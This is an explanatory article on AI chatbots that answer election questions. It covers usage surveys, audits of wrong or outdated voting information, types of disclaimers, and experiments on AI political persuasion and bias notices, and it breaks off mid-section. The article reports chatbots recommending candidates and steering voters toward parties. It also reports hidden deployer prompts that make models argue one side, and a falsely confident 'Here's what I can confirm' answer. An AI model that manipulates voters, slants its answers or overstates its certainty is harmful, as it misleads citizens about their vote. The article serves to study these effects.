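# Disclaimers and Warnings on AI Tools That Inform the Public About Politics

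## AI tools that inform the public about politics, their errors and their warnings

AI tools that inform the public about politics are programs that answer questions about elections, parties, candidates or government services in ordinary language. Most run on a large language model, a system that learns from huge amounts of text to produce likely continuations of what a user types. The output reads fluently even when its facts are wrong, so operators usually show a warning, meaning any text or sign about the limits, origin or motives of the tool or its output. The most familiar warning is a permanently displayed line such as "AI can make mistakes".

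General chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot take questions on any subject, including elections. Some smaller tools answer only from a fixed set of documents. The German assistant wahl.chat, for instance, works from party manifestos. It resembles the older voting advice applications, websites that compare a voter's views with the positions of parties or candidates. Ash, Galletta and Opocher argue that chatbots with curated sources could make it much easier for voters to inform themselves. Public bodies also run information bots, such as New York City's MyCity chatbot. Search engines now place AI-written summaries above their results, so many people read AI answers about politics without looking for them.

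### How many people use them

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of AI, ran one of the more careful surveys. *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports the answers of 2,499 eligible voters questioned in the four days after the general election of July 4, 2024. Among those who used chatbots, 32% had used one to research current affairs or political issues before the vote, equivalent to 13% of all eligible voters. The abstract dates this use to the week before the election, while the results section refers less precisely to the lead-up. When the same people were asked about their sources of political information over the previous four weeks, 9% named chatbots and 54% named television. Of those who used chatbots for politics, 87% thought the information was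 accurate and 62% thought it was politically neutral.

American figures vary much more widely. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026), a Washington Post investigation, cites a National Conference on Citizenship survey in which 2 in 5 Americans said they had used AI to look up election information. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that in a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 adults in mid-October, only 8% were using chatbots for information about that year's elections. Other polls' results are closer to Pew's. Anchor Change, a newsletter on technology and politics, found that 9% of voters had ever used AI tools to learn about politics or decide how to vote, and Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* found that 15% of registered voters planned to ask a chatbot.

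The gap between the 2 in 5 figure and Pew's 8% is probably due partly to how the questions were worded. "Artificial intelligence" can include the summaries above search results, and "have used" can cover any earlier election. AP-NORC (2026) found that the share of adults who use AI-powered search results daily had risen from 7% to 15% in two years, compared with 11% who use chatbots daily. The 2 in 5 figure may therefore be closer to the share of people who have seen AI answers about elections, and Pew's 8% to the share who went to a chatbot for them. *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026) reports that 40% of that 8% wanted practical details such as polling places or registration, and the same share wanted suggestions about how to choose a candidate.

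### What a warning could cost

People who avoid a helpful tool because of a warning lose its benefits, and Luettgau and colleagues measured how large those benefits are. They asked 1,147 UK residents to rate, on a seven-point scale, how much they agreed with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy. Each person then researched two of the four issues, using either a chatbot or an ordinary search engine, and rated all the statements again. The two issues they had not researched served as the comparison.

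Researching an issue widened the gap between belief in true statements and belief in false ones by 0.26 points, beyond any change on the other two issues. This effect differed by only 0.02 points between chatbot users and search users. Chatbot users took 17.9 minutes on average, while search users took 19.8. Luettgau and colleagues conclude that chatbots inform people as well as search does, which is slightly stronger than their results support. The 95% interval for the 0.02-point difference runs from −0.09 to 0.13, well beyond the ±0.05 range they had set in advance as negligible, so either method could still have a modest advantage.

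The harm done by a warning depends on what users do after it scares them away from the tool. Those who switch to a search engine lose about two minutes, but those who drop the question miss everything they would have learned. Scaring users away from a purpose-built tool might also reduce turnout. *A nonpartisan source-grounded AI voter guide is perceived as trustworthy* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas, in which those who used a voter-information chatbot reported higher intentions to vote.

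These results do not apply to practical questions about voting. The British participants researched broad national issues, for which there is plenty of good material online and one wrong sentence does limited harm. A voter who asks for a registration deadline needs a single local fact to be right. The models have also changed since the study, and the UK AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* acknowledges that later releases may behave differently.

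### How the answers go wrong

A hallucination is a plausible statement by an AI model that is false or unsupported by the model's sources. When the Post's reporters asked ChatGPT for a voter guide for an address in Missouri, the guide included a US Senate race that did not exist. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* records that Meta's Llama 2 model had earlier told testers that Californians can vote by text message, which no American state allows.

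Other answers were out of date. Google's AI Mode listed Representative Steny Hoyer of Maryland as facing a Republican challenger in 2026, although Hoyer had announced his retirement in January. States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* explains that elections are prone to this sort of error because deadlines, mail-ballot procedures, polling places and candidate lists differ by state, county and even precinct, and change every election cycle. Jevin West, who co-founded the Center for an Informed Public at the University of Washington, saw less excuse for the errors, telling the Post that where and when people vote, and who is running, "aren't changing that fast".

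Political slant is harder to establish than a wrong date because there is seldom an agreed right answer, but some cases are clear. The campaign group Ekō found that Meta AI, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok recommended candidates to users ahead of Brazil's 2026 elections, according to *AI Chatbots Spread Election Misinformation and Recommend Candidates in Brazil* (2026), an entry in the OECD's public log of AI incidents. *Chatbots show political bias and steer voters toward some parties, analysis finds* also reports that popular chatbots tend to favor certain parties when users ask whom to vote for.

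A model's political slant can also change over time. Fortune (2025) reported on a large study of the 2024 US campaign in which researchers tracked the traits that models linked to each candidate. After Kamala Harris replaced Joe Biden, Biden's scores fell on almost every adjective except "incompetent", while Donald Trump gained on "competent" and "trustworthy". A notice that stated which way a model leaned could be out of date within weeks. A change in users' opinions also does not prove that a model is slanted. In the British experiment, research with chatbots moved people towards progressive views about as much as research with search engines did.

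A small change in wording, or a switch of language, can change an AI tool's answer or whether it answers at all. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a chatbot that refused a request but complied once the user reworded it. Innovating for the Public Good (2026) reports in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that 32% of attempts to ask voting questions in Spanish ended in a refusal, an error or no answer, against 14% for the same questions in English. One sensible reply is therefore weak evidence of what another user will get.

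Whoever deploys a model can also give it instructions that the user never sees, including instructions to persuade. Luettgau and colleagues tested such hidden instructions in a second study with 1,711 participants, telling one version of GPT-4o to argue for a randomly chosen side of each issue and another to support whatever the user already believed. Neither version changed beliefs measurably more than the plain model did. That is reassuring about those particular prompts, but the experiment also shows that a few lines of text can turn a research assistant into an advocate.

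### The audits of autumn 2026

Shortly before the US midterm elections in November 2026, two groups published large tests of how often chatbots get election facts wrong. For the Post, Schaul and Duncan had six popular chatbots write voter guides for addresses in every US county, and analyzed more than 3,000 of them. Every voter has a House race on the ballot, so a usable guide has to name the right congressional district. In 48% of cases the guide named no district, and 22% of the guides that did name one got it wrong. Overall, about 11% of the guides named a wrong district and 41% named the right one. The news article *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) presented the 48% as an error rate, although those guides left the district out rather than naming a wrong one.

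Claude and Alexa+ gave the wrong district most often, each for more than 1 in 5 addresses. ChatGPT, AI Mode and Perplexity did so least often, but only because they usually named no district. A chatbot that omits the district is less useful but also less dangerous, and a single score doesn't distinguish omissions from wrong answers.

For the second audit, the US group Innovating for the Public Good commissioned the consultancy Dewey Digital, part of the Dewey Square Group, to follow seven AI platforms across 63 battleground races. Dewey used Google's autocomplete suggestions verbatim as its questions and had collected 151,872 answers by late October. In an October sample of these answers, 13.9% of those about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate on a stated fact, and 5.9% could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. Across all kinds of question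 in the sample, 5.1% of answers contained a clear factual error. On voting questions, about a third of Claude's answers were wrong or out of date, compared with about a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. The report was interim, and collection was due to continue through Election Day.

The two audits gave the chatbots different tasks, which accounts for much of the gap between the Post's 22% and Dewey's 13.9%. Matching a street address to a district requires a precise lookup, and the Post's figure excludes every guide that avoided it. Dewey's questions were common ones, and many are answered on well-known pages. The Post's sample also averages about one guide per county, so a county with a few thousand residents counts as much as Los Angeles County.

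Other tests found different error rates, again because their methods differed. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) judged 29% of 2,400 answers from six models incomplete, inaccurate or outdated, and said 12% could mislead. The 29% includes incomplete answers, which raises the figure. Forum AI found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of election answers from four chatbots, according to Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). At the low end, the States United Democracy Center found verifiable errors in 6.9% of Google's AI answers and 8.2% of ChatGPT's in 2025. According to CyberScoop, a 2026 follow-up found no such errors, though lists of candidates were still incomplete.

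Amazon told the Post that it had identified the cause of Alexa's errors and paused making voter guides. (Amazon's executive chairman, Jeff Bezos, owns the Post.) Microsoft said it was looking into the results. Anthropic pointed to its safeguards and to a new partnership with Democracy Works that brings official state voting information into Claude. Google said its systems check generated claims against trusted data. Perplexity declined to comment, and SpaceXAI did not reply.

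OpenAI, which has also partnered with Democracy Works, said it fixes problems when it learns of them and that ChatGPT shows its sources so that people can "assess the reliability of the information themselves". In one of the Post's examples, checking the source would not have helped. For an address in Burke County, Georgia, ChatGPT cited a small website, myvotega.com, that placed the county in the wrong district. A careful voter who followed the link would have found the same mistake and taken it for confirmation.

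### The kinds of warning

Warnings differ in what they tell the user and in where the user meets them.

| Kind | What it tells the user | Example and usual place |
|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer | The tool's output may be wrong; the text is the same for every answer | "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info.", below the box where the user types |
| AI-generated label | An AI made the content; nothing about accuracy | "[AI generated]", at the end of a summary in the OECD incident log |
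| Bias notice | The tool may lean towards a political side | A sentence shown before or beside the answers |
| Persuasion warning | The tool may have instructions to change the user's mind | A sentence before or after a conversation, mostly in experiments |
| Answer-level cue | Something about one answer or claim | A source link, a stated confidence or a highlighted doubtful passage, in or under the answer |

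A general disclaimer is weak because readers can't use it to judge how often a tool is wrong or which answers are wrong. The same sentence appears under a tool that gets one voting question in ten wrong and a tool that gets one in three wrong, and it appears under their correct answers too. Poor placement weakens it further. The Post's reporters found that most of the voter guides carried a notice of possible error or a pointer to state-run lookup tools, but often below hundreds of words of confident and partly incorrect text.

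Readers can easily mistake an AI-generated label for a judgment of quality. The OECD put such a label on a summary about chatbots spreading election misinformation, but the label doesn't indicate whether the summary is correct. Labels also tend not to carry over when content is reused. Myvotega.com marked much of its content as AI-generated, but ChatGPT still picked up the site's error and repeated it.

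The Post did not mention bias notices or persuasion warnings in describing what the chatbots displayed. Companies that run chatbots have an obvious reason to avoid both, since either one casts doubt on the company's motives as well as its accuracy. Researchers commonly give the advice that such notices would contain. Hsu reported in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* that Adam Berinsky, an MIT political scientist studying how chatbots answer voters, warned against treating AI as a neutral source.

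Answer-level cues can in principle distinguish doubtful answers from sound ones, which a disclaimer cannot do. They can also mislead. Claude introduced one of its lists for Wyoming with "Here's what I can confirm" and then named as Senate candidates two people who were running for state offices. That false assurance was probably worse than no cue. ChatGPT and Claude also place a link to a partner's verified information under many election answers. West called the link a step in the right direction. It falls somewhere between a disclaimer and a cue because the question's topic triggers it, whether the answer is right or wrong.

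### What a warning is for

An operator who wants a warning to change what people believe should aim for discernment, the ability to accept correct answers and reject wrong ones. Discernment differs from skepticism, which is the recognition that an answer may be wrong. If 13.9% of answers on voting logistics are wrong, a reader skeptical enough to reject them all discards about six correct answers for each wrong one.

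A warning can instead encourage readers to check the answer against another source, but the tools often fail to direct them to one. The States United Democracy Center found that AI platforms directed voters to their state's official election website less than half the time. West also told the Post that people should verify with official sources, "but that's not where consumers are going". In Pew's survey, 71% of those who used chatbots for election information did so to check things they had heard or read elsewhere. These people already believe they are double-checking when they see an instruction to do so.

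The remaining aim of a warning is to protect the operator. A company that has told its users about possible errors can more easily argue that they relied on an answer at their own risk, and some laws require a notice anyway. A line of small print under a long wrong answer may be enough for this purpose, because the notice only has to have been displayed.

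## What a warning has to do to help a user

A disclaimer does not change the answer, so it can help only by changing what the user does. When the answer is wrong, the user has to notice the disclaimer, understand it, doubt the answer, check it, find the error and decide differently. Most users who miss one of these steps will act on the wrong answer as if there had been no disclaimer.

### From noticing to deciding

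*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) divides the later steps into skepticism, verification and reliance. Verification is checking an answer against another source, though a user can do this and still miss the error. Reliance is letting the answer affect the decision. The distinction matters because people can doubt an answer and use it anyway, or reject it without having found any mistake. Researchers mostly record reliance alone, and only two of the 18 studies in the review's table examined skepticism.

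An example with invented rates shows how few people a disclaimer may protect. Suppose a chatbot gives the same wrong answer to 1,000 people, and 500 of them notice the disclaimer. Of those 500, 300 (60%) doubt the answer, 120 of the doubters (40%) check it, and 72 of the checkers (60%) find the error. The disclaimer has then protected about 7% of users. The share would be even lower if some people noticed the disclaimer without understanding it, or found the error without acting on it.

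Because the rates multiply, doubling any one of them doubles the share of users protected. That share would reach 14% if everybody noticed the disclaimer, or if the link persuaded 80% of doubters to check instead of 40%. Larger type alone therefore cannot protect more than 14% of users, and habituation, the fading of attention to a familiar warning, reduces its effect.

Users don't readily doubt an answer, either. Blanchard and colleagues point to research in which people seldom assessed the truth of what a cooperative partner told them unless something prompted them to. Something odd in the answer can prompt a user to do so, as can knowing that a certain type of content, such as a citation or a figure, is often wrong. The warning "AI can make mistakes" provides neither. "Check important info" is little better, because it leaves users to work out which information is important and where to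 check it.

The tools could make checking easier by linking to official election websites, but they often don't. Omissions are especially hard to catch. In the States United Democracy Center's latest tests, according to CyberScoop's *AI is getting better at election facts*, ChatGPT gave incomplete lists of candidates for governor in 88.9% of its answers about current primaries. A voter who looked up every name on such a list would find that they were all real candidates, and could easily fail to notice that someone was missing.

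Checking facts is also a poor defence against persuasion, because a chatbot can change someone's views substantially using only true facts that favour one side. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that, of 12,681 factual claims scored from conversations in an experiment on persuasive chatbots, 95.7% were more accurate than not. A disclaimer about mistakes leads users to look for errors when they should be looking for one-sidedness.

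In the invented example, 180 people doubted the answer but never checked it. Some of them will have used it anyway. Others will have discarded it, which protected them this time, but the same habit would also make them discard correct answers.

### Doubt and discernment

Signal detection theory gives a way to measure that cost. As Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, explains, it is the main method for analysing experiments on the senses, and it separates an observer's ability to tell whether a signal is present from the observer's general readiness to say yes. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply it to people who receive advice from an AI. Following correct advice counts as a hit and following wrong advice as a false alarm. With H as the hit rate and F as the false-alarm rate, the two measures are:

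- sensitivity, d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- response bias, c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. A d′ of zero means the person follows wrong advice as often as right advice. A negative c means the person tends to accept advice whether it is right or wrong.

At the error rate that Dewey Digital found for voting logistics, 139 of 1,000 answers are wrong. Suppose users accept 90% of all answers, and a disclaimer lowers this to 80% for right and wrong answers alike (both figures are invented). Without the disclaimer, users accept about 125 wrong answers and 775 right ones. With it, they accept about 111 wrong answers and 689 right ones, which is 14 fewer wrong answers and 86 fewer right ones. Response bias has moved from −1.28 to −0.84, so users have become more cautious, but sensitivity remains zero.

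If an experiment showed people only the wrong answers, this disclaimer would look like a success, because acceptance fell by ten percentage points. In *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work*, Guay, Berinsky and colleagues (2023) warn against that design. They recommend showing people both true and false items, using the difference between the average ratings of the two as the main result, and only then looking at each kind separately. In the example, that difference is zero with or without the disclaimer.

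A more discriminating cue would lower acceptance of wrong answers more than of right ones. Suppose users accept 90% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones, and highlighting doubtful passages lowers these figures to 88% and 50%. Users would then reject about 28 more wrong answers and about 17 more right ones, and d′ would rise from roughly 0.8 to 1.2.

People may find it hard to accept an AI's correct answers and reject its wrong ones. Berger and colleagues reanalysed over 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and rating headlines. When the AI disagreed with someone's first judgment and was right, the person switched to its answer 34% of the time. When it disagreed and was wrong, the person still switched about 20% of the time. Explanations from the AI did not clearly improve people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones overall.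 These people had made a judgment before seeing the AI's answer, which made them slow to take advice. Someone asking a chatbot for a registration deadline usually has no answer in mind, and will probably accept far more of what it says.

*The Decision to Verify* (2026) examines a situation closer to ordinary chatbot use. Participants who trusted chatbots more did better when the chatbot's answer was correct and worse when it was incorrect. A disclaimer that only lowers trust would therefore reduce users' mistakes when the chatbot is wrong but increase them when it is right.

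### When general doubt is worth its cost

The exchange can still be a good one if accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one. Let p be the share of answers that are wrong, and let the disclaimer lower acceptance of every answer by the same amount, d. Call the harm of accepting a wrong answer W and the harm of rejecting a right one R. For each answer shown, the disclaimer prevents harm of p × d × W on average and causes harm of (1 − p) × d × R. The first is larger when

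W / R > (1 − p) / p

At 13.9%, the right-hand side is 861/139, or about 6.2, so the disclaimer helps only if a wrong answer does more than six times as much harm as the loss of a right one. Because d cancels out, a more forceful disclaimer of the same kind must meet the same condition.

This is a special case of a standard result. *Atomoxetine modulates the relationship between perceptual abilities and response bias*, a study of perception in monkeys, uses the general formula for the best response bias, which multiplies the odds that a target is absent by a ratio of payoffs. Someone who can't tell right answers from wrong ones can base a decision only on those odds and payoffs.

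The threshold depends heavily on which audit p comes from. At the high end, the British think tank Demos found factual errors in 34.1% of chatbots' answers about elections, according to *Thinktank urges Government to close regulatory gap on “unreliable” AI services* in Local Government Lawyer.

| Test | Answers with errors | Harm ratio needed |
|---|---|---|
| States United, ChatGPT in 2025 | 8.2% | 11 to 1 |
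| Dewey Digital, voting logistics | 13.9% | 6 to 1 |
| Demos, UK elections | 34.1% | 2 to 1 |
| Forum AI, election questions | nearly 36% | just under 2 to 1 |

Whether a warning helps also depends on what counts as a wrong answer. Forum AI judged that 90% of election answers failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, as Bloomberg reported. By that standard, almost any doubt a warning raises would help users. States United's 2026 tests found no factual errors, so a disclaimer there could only have led users to doubt correct answers.

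General disclaimers therefore become harder to justify as the tools improve. Acerbi, Altay and Mercier (2022), in *Research note*, made a similar argument about misinformation in the news. Because false news is rare, getting people to reject it brought only very small benefits in their simulations compared with getting them to trust reliable sources more. The same holds for chatbots with low error rates. If 5.1% of answers are wrong, as in Dewey's whole October sample, and users accept 90% of all answers, right or wrong, then getting them to reject every wrong answer would spare them about 46 errors per 1,000 answers. Raising their acceptance of right answers from 90% to 95% would gain them about 47 right answers.

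### A voting deadline and a party's position

A disclaimer on a voting deadline is easy to justify if voters who doubt the date check it on the state's website. Checking a correct date takes them a minute, while trusting a date that is too late loses them the vote, so the ratio of harms is far above six to one. But the disclaimer may also lose someone the vote if it makes them doubt a correct date and they give up on the question instead of checking.

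A rough calculation shows how many doubters can give up before the disclaimer does more harm than good. Assume that doubters who check always find the right date without real difficulty, and that those who give up miss the vote as surely as those who act on a wrong date. If a share p of answers are wrong and a share q of doubters give up, the disclaimer saves votes in proportion to p × (1 − q) and loses them in proportion to (1 − p) × q. It saves more votes than it loses only if the share of doubters who give up is smaller than the share of answers that are wrong. With 13.9% of answers wrong, that limit is about one doubter in seven.

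The real limit may be tighter because many errors are harmless. For example, nobody loses a vote because an answer gives a deadline that is a week too early. Dewey put the share of seriously misleading answers on voting logistics at 5.9%, and at that rate the limit is about one doubter in 17 giving up. But some people who give up will still vote because a friend or a leaflet tells them the date. Operators have more control over q than over most of these factors, because they can link directly to the official page.

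When an AI tool summarizes a party's position, believing a wrong summary and rejecting a correct one usually do a voter about the same harm. The voter either gains one false belief about the party or misses one true one, and neither is likely to decide a vote alone. Because the harms are so close, a general disclaimer helps users only if more than half the summaries are wrong. Checking a summary also takes longer than checking a date, because the source is often a manifesto of many pages.

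There are exceptions. Someone who votes on a single issue can be badly misled by one wrong summary, and some questions carry a much higher risk of error than the average. *Polistemics* (2026) tests language models on party positions from the official German and Dutch voting advice applications, and deliberately degrades the evidence they receive. In some cases the relevant passage is missing or vague, and in others it appears beside a conflicting passage from another party or among several similar ones. A warning that appeared only when a party's documents were silent or contradictory would be more likely to pass the test than one under every answer. But it could also create an implied truth effect, in which people take the absence of a warning as a sign of accuracy.

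### Resistance or trust

The examples so far are based on the assumption that a disclaimer makes people more doubtful. Psychologists have good reasons to expect this, but there is also a case that a disclaimer makes people less doubtful.

The simplest reason a warning might make users accept fewer answers of every kind is that it lowers the chatbot's credibility. People give weight to a source they consider both expert and trustworthy. According to a Lumen Learning textbook, they may discount even an expert who seems to be arguing out of self-interest, such as a witness on a lawyer's payroll. A disclaimer would probably make a chatbot seem less expert, and a persuasion warning would probably make it seem less trustworthy.

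*The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994) describes how people learn over time what persuaders want and which tactics they use, and how they draw on that knowledge to cope with persuasion. *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research* (Isaac and Calder, 2025) defines this knowledge as consumers' familiarity with common marketing tactics and their assumptions about marketers' goals. A user who learns that a chatbot may have instructions to persuade can start to see a one-sided list of facts as a tactic. The warning "AI can make mistakes" gives users no reason to suspect a tactic, because mistakes are not deliberate.

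Experiments on forewarning suggest that warned people resist persuasion. Wood and Quinn (2003), in *Forewarned and Forearmed?*, pooled studies in which some participants learned in advance that they would hear an argument against their own view. Across 17 comparisons, warned people moved towards the argument by an average of 0.38 standard deviations less than unwarned people who also heard it. The effect was similar whether the warning mentioned an intent to persuade or only the topic of the argument and which side it would take.

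People who are warned about a message seem to resist it by arguing against it. In six experiments that varied how much the topic mattered to participants, the warning's effect was 0.92 standard deviations when the topic mattered a great deal and practically zero when it did not. Distracting people between the warning and the message removed the effect. In two experiments that Petty and Cacioppo published in 1977, participants wrote down their thoughts after the warning and then heard the message. They ended up about three-quarters of a standard deviation further from the message's position than people who had received neither the warning nor the message.

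Oddly, when experimenters measured opinions after the warning but before the message, people had already moved towards the message's position, by 0.37 standard deviations across 20 studies. The shift was large when they expected the message to come from an expert and absent when they expected it from a peer. Wood and Quinn attribute this to people who expect to lose an argument conceding early so as not to feel gullible later. The shift disappeared when the experimenters cancelled the message. A study that asked chatbot users for their opinions straight after a warning could therefore find the opposite of the warning's eventual effect.

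These experiments are much closer to a persuasion warning before a political conversation than to small print under a polling-place address. Resisting a chatbot's claims is also different from judging which of them are true. If most of the claims are true, a user who argues back will mostly be rejecting true claims.

According to the honesty-signal hypothesis, a disclaimer will raise trust. If people discount sources that argue in their own interest, they may trust a company more when it admits a weakness. Blanchard and colleagues note that thinking about a persuader's tactics can increase credibility when the tactic itself seems credible, and that how users read disclaimers in this respect "remains unstudied". The hypothesis is plausible for a frank and unusual admission, but less so for a stock sentence that users see on most chatbots, since an admission that every company makes is weak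 evidence that any of them is honest. If the hypothesis is right, disclaimers would do harm by leading users to accept more wrong answers along with the right ones.

Experiments can distinguish between these accounts. If a disclaimer works by lowering the tool's credibility as a source, people should trust the tool less and accept fewer of its answers, right or wrong, even on neutral factual questions. If it works through forewarning or persuasion knowledge, people should change their opinions less and counterargue more, with a stronger effect on topics they care about, while their trust in the tool for other purposes could stay the same. If it works as a signal of honesty, people who see the disclaimer should trust the tool more than people who don't, particularly if they believe the company chose to show it.

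*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports an early result that fits forewarning best. The warning it tested cut political persuasion by about half, while trust in generative AI fell by less than one point on a 100-point scale, a change too small to distinguish from zero. But the warning mentioned both honest mistakes and hidden motives, so the experiment can't show which made people resist.

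A finding of no effect would be harder to interpret. Users may not have seen the disclaimer, or some may have trusted the tool less for its errors while others trusted it more for its honesty. Researchers can distinguish these possibilities by asking participants whether they noticed the disclaimer and having them rate the tool's competence and honesty separately.

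## Experiments on political persuasion by AI

In experiments, telling people that an AI wrote a political message has not made the message measurably less persuasive. Telling them that the AI leans against their party, or that it may have been instructed to persuade them, has usually reduced its influence by a quarter to a half. It is less certain whether these stronger warnings benefit people, because they also make people resist the AI when it is right.

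### Labels that name the author

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, tested the simplest kind of notice, a label saying that AI wrote the message. They recruited Americans online on July 1 and 2, 2024, and kept the 1,601 who passed an attention check. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote a message of about 100 words on each of four issues: geoengineering, drug imports, salaries for college athletes and the liability of social media platforms. Each message cited evidence and quoted an expert, and the researchers corrected factual errors by hand. They chose issues on which few people hold firm views, so that the messages could persuade readers and the label would have an effect to reduce.

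Participants rated their support for a proposal from 0 to 100, read the message about it and rated their support again. One group read that the message came from "an expert AI model trained in U.S. policy". Another read that it came from a human policy expert, and the rest read nothing about the author. The message was the same for everyone.

Support rose by 9.74 points on average. The rise was 9.44 points with the AI label, 10.73 with the human label and 9.35 with no label. After adjustment for people's starting views, the AI label and no label differed by 0.11 points, with a 95% interval from −1.73 to 1.96, so the AI label probably didn't remove more than about a fifth of the message's effect. People who saw the AI label were also about as likely as everyone else to find the message accurate and to be willing to share it.

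Disbelief does not explain why the AI label failed. Of the people who saw it, 94.6% passed a check on whether they accepted the stated author, although the check seems to have counted people as passing if they had not questioned the authorship until the researchers raised it. (The abstract gives 94.6% for both labeled groups, but the results section gives 89.3% for the human-label group.) Excluding those who failed the check did not change the comparison between the AI label and no label.

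Participants above the median age moved about three points less with the AI label than with the human label. A labeling rule would leave human writing unlabeled, so the comparison between the AI label and no label matters more. In that comparison, the older group's difference was small enough that it could be due to chance.

A more serious weakness is that the label called the AI an "expert", which praised it as well as identifying it. A plain label might have had a larger effect. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* removes most of that doubt. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults talked with a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policy positions, which the researchers chose because people had shifted their views on them in an earlier study. Before the chat, one group saw a card for at least ten seconds saying that their partner was "an AI chatbot, not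 a person", and a banner repeated the message throughout the chat.

Attitudes moved by 13.1 points on a 100-point scale among people who saw the label and by 12.6 points among those who saw no label. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had decided in advance that a difference within 3.7 points either way would count as negligible, and the result fell well inside that range. Almost everyone who saw the label remembered it (97.8%), but it gave them no new information, because at least 98% of every group, including the unlabeled one, knew they had been talking to an AI.

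Labels can matter more when the content's value as evidence depends on who or what made it. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labels on AI-generated images reduced belief in what the images implied by 0.21 to 0.25 standard deviations. A photograph is no longer evidence once the viewer knows it is fake, but learning that AI wrote an argument for paying college athletes doesn't change how sound the argument is.

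### Notices that name a slant

In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested bias notices on 2,144 Americans in December 2025 and January 2026. Each participant held at least one of six beliefs that conflict with the consensus among academic economists, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. ChatGPT, running GPT-4.1, then tried to change their minds over three rounds of conversation. It was told to be persuasive but not to invent evidence. Among participants who saw no notice, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a 0-to-4 scale.

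One group first read an undirected notice, which named no political side. It said that companies try to reduce bias in their models but that no system can be perfectly neutral, and it advised readers to treat the answers as "helpful tools rather than definitive sources of truth on complex or contested issues". This notice is the closest in these experiments to the disclaimers that real chatbots carry, and it had no measurable effect. People who read it ended up 0.026 points closer to the misconception than people who saw no notice (standard error 0.089). The data are therefore compatible with a cut in persuasion of up to about 17%, but not much more.

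This is discouraging for ordinary disclaimers, since the notice was longer than any of them and appeared on its own before the conversation. But the notice also reassured readers about the companies' efforts, so a blunter sentence such as "AI can make mistakes" might have had slightly more effect.

Notices worked much better when they warned of bias against the reader's own side, cutting persuasion by 23% (95% interval, 9% to 35%). Republicans read that ChatGPT's training data included a lot of left-leaning material and that its answers might carry "subtle biases against conservative positions". Democrats read a similar notice with the sides reversed.

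A stronger version added facts about Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Republicans learned that Altman had once compared Donald Trump to Adolf Hitler and had given $200,000 to help reelect Joe Biden. Democrats learned that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund. Each side also saw a photograph of Altman with a politician from the other party. This version cut persuasion by 28% (interval 16% to 40%). The share of people who moved from at least moderate agreement with the misconception to no agreement or to the economists' position fell from 34.4% to 22.1%.

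The transcripts give some idea of how this happened. DiGiuseppe and Robison had an AI model compare pairs of conversations and judge in which one the human argued more. People who had read the stronger notice wrote more and argued more, but they were not clearly more dismissive. Forewarning theory predicts this kind of counterarguing. As a side effect, the notice reduced trust in AI chatbots by 0.10 standard deviations and willingness to use ChatGPT again to challenge one's own opinions by 0.20.

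Spotting a slant without help seems to protect people less, though the evidence is thin. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) gave 299 Democrats and Republicans a neutral, liberal or conservative chatbot without warning them about bias. The slant came from hidden instructions added to each message, such as "Respond as a radical left U.S. Democrat", which Petrova (2025) quotes in *Just a few chats with a biased AI*. Participants used the chatbot to learn about obscure topics, including covenant marriage and the Lacey Act of 1900. They also played a mayor dividing a budget among four services.

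The slanted models swayed people in both tasks, often against their own party's leanings. Democrats who consulted the conservative model took an average of 5.7 percentage points of the budget away from education and gave 5.5 more to veterans. Republicans who consulted the liberal model took 6.6 points from public safety and gave 5.0 more to education.

When Fisher and colleagues asked afterwards, 54% of those who had used a slanted model said it was probably or definitely biased. Their opinions and budgets had shifted about as much as those of people who did not notice a bias. This is only tentative evidence that knowing about a slant, as a bias notice would ensure, is not enough to protect people. Those who noticed the bias may have been those whose chatbot pushed its views hardest, which would hide any protection that noticing gave them. Some may have noticed only when asked, too late to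 argue back. Fisher and colleagues warn that the sample may have been too small to detect an effect.

Fisher and colleagues also found signs that people who said they knew more about AI than the general public were less influenced. The clearest result was among Democrats on the conservative topics (p = 0.01), and two of the budget comparisons came close to significance. With that many comparisons, a few such results could easily be due to chance, and only 49 Democrats and 71 Republicans said they knew more. They call the finding a hypothesis for further work, but the data can't support their later recommendation of AI education as possibly a more robust remedy than changing the models.

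### Warnings about an intent to persuade

Orchinik and Rand tested a warning about motives in two studies. The warning said that language models "sometimes make honest mistakes" but can also have other motives, that people can prompt them "to persuade or manipulate", and that the models may emphasize one side of an issue. It did not say whether the chatbot in the coming conversation had such instructions, although the chatbot did have them.

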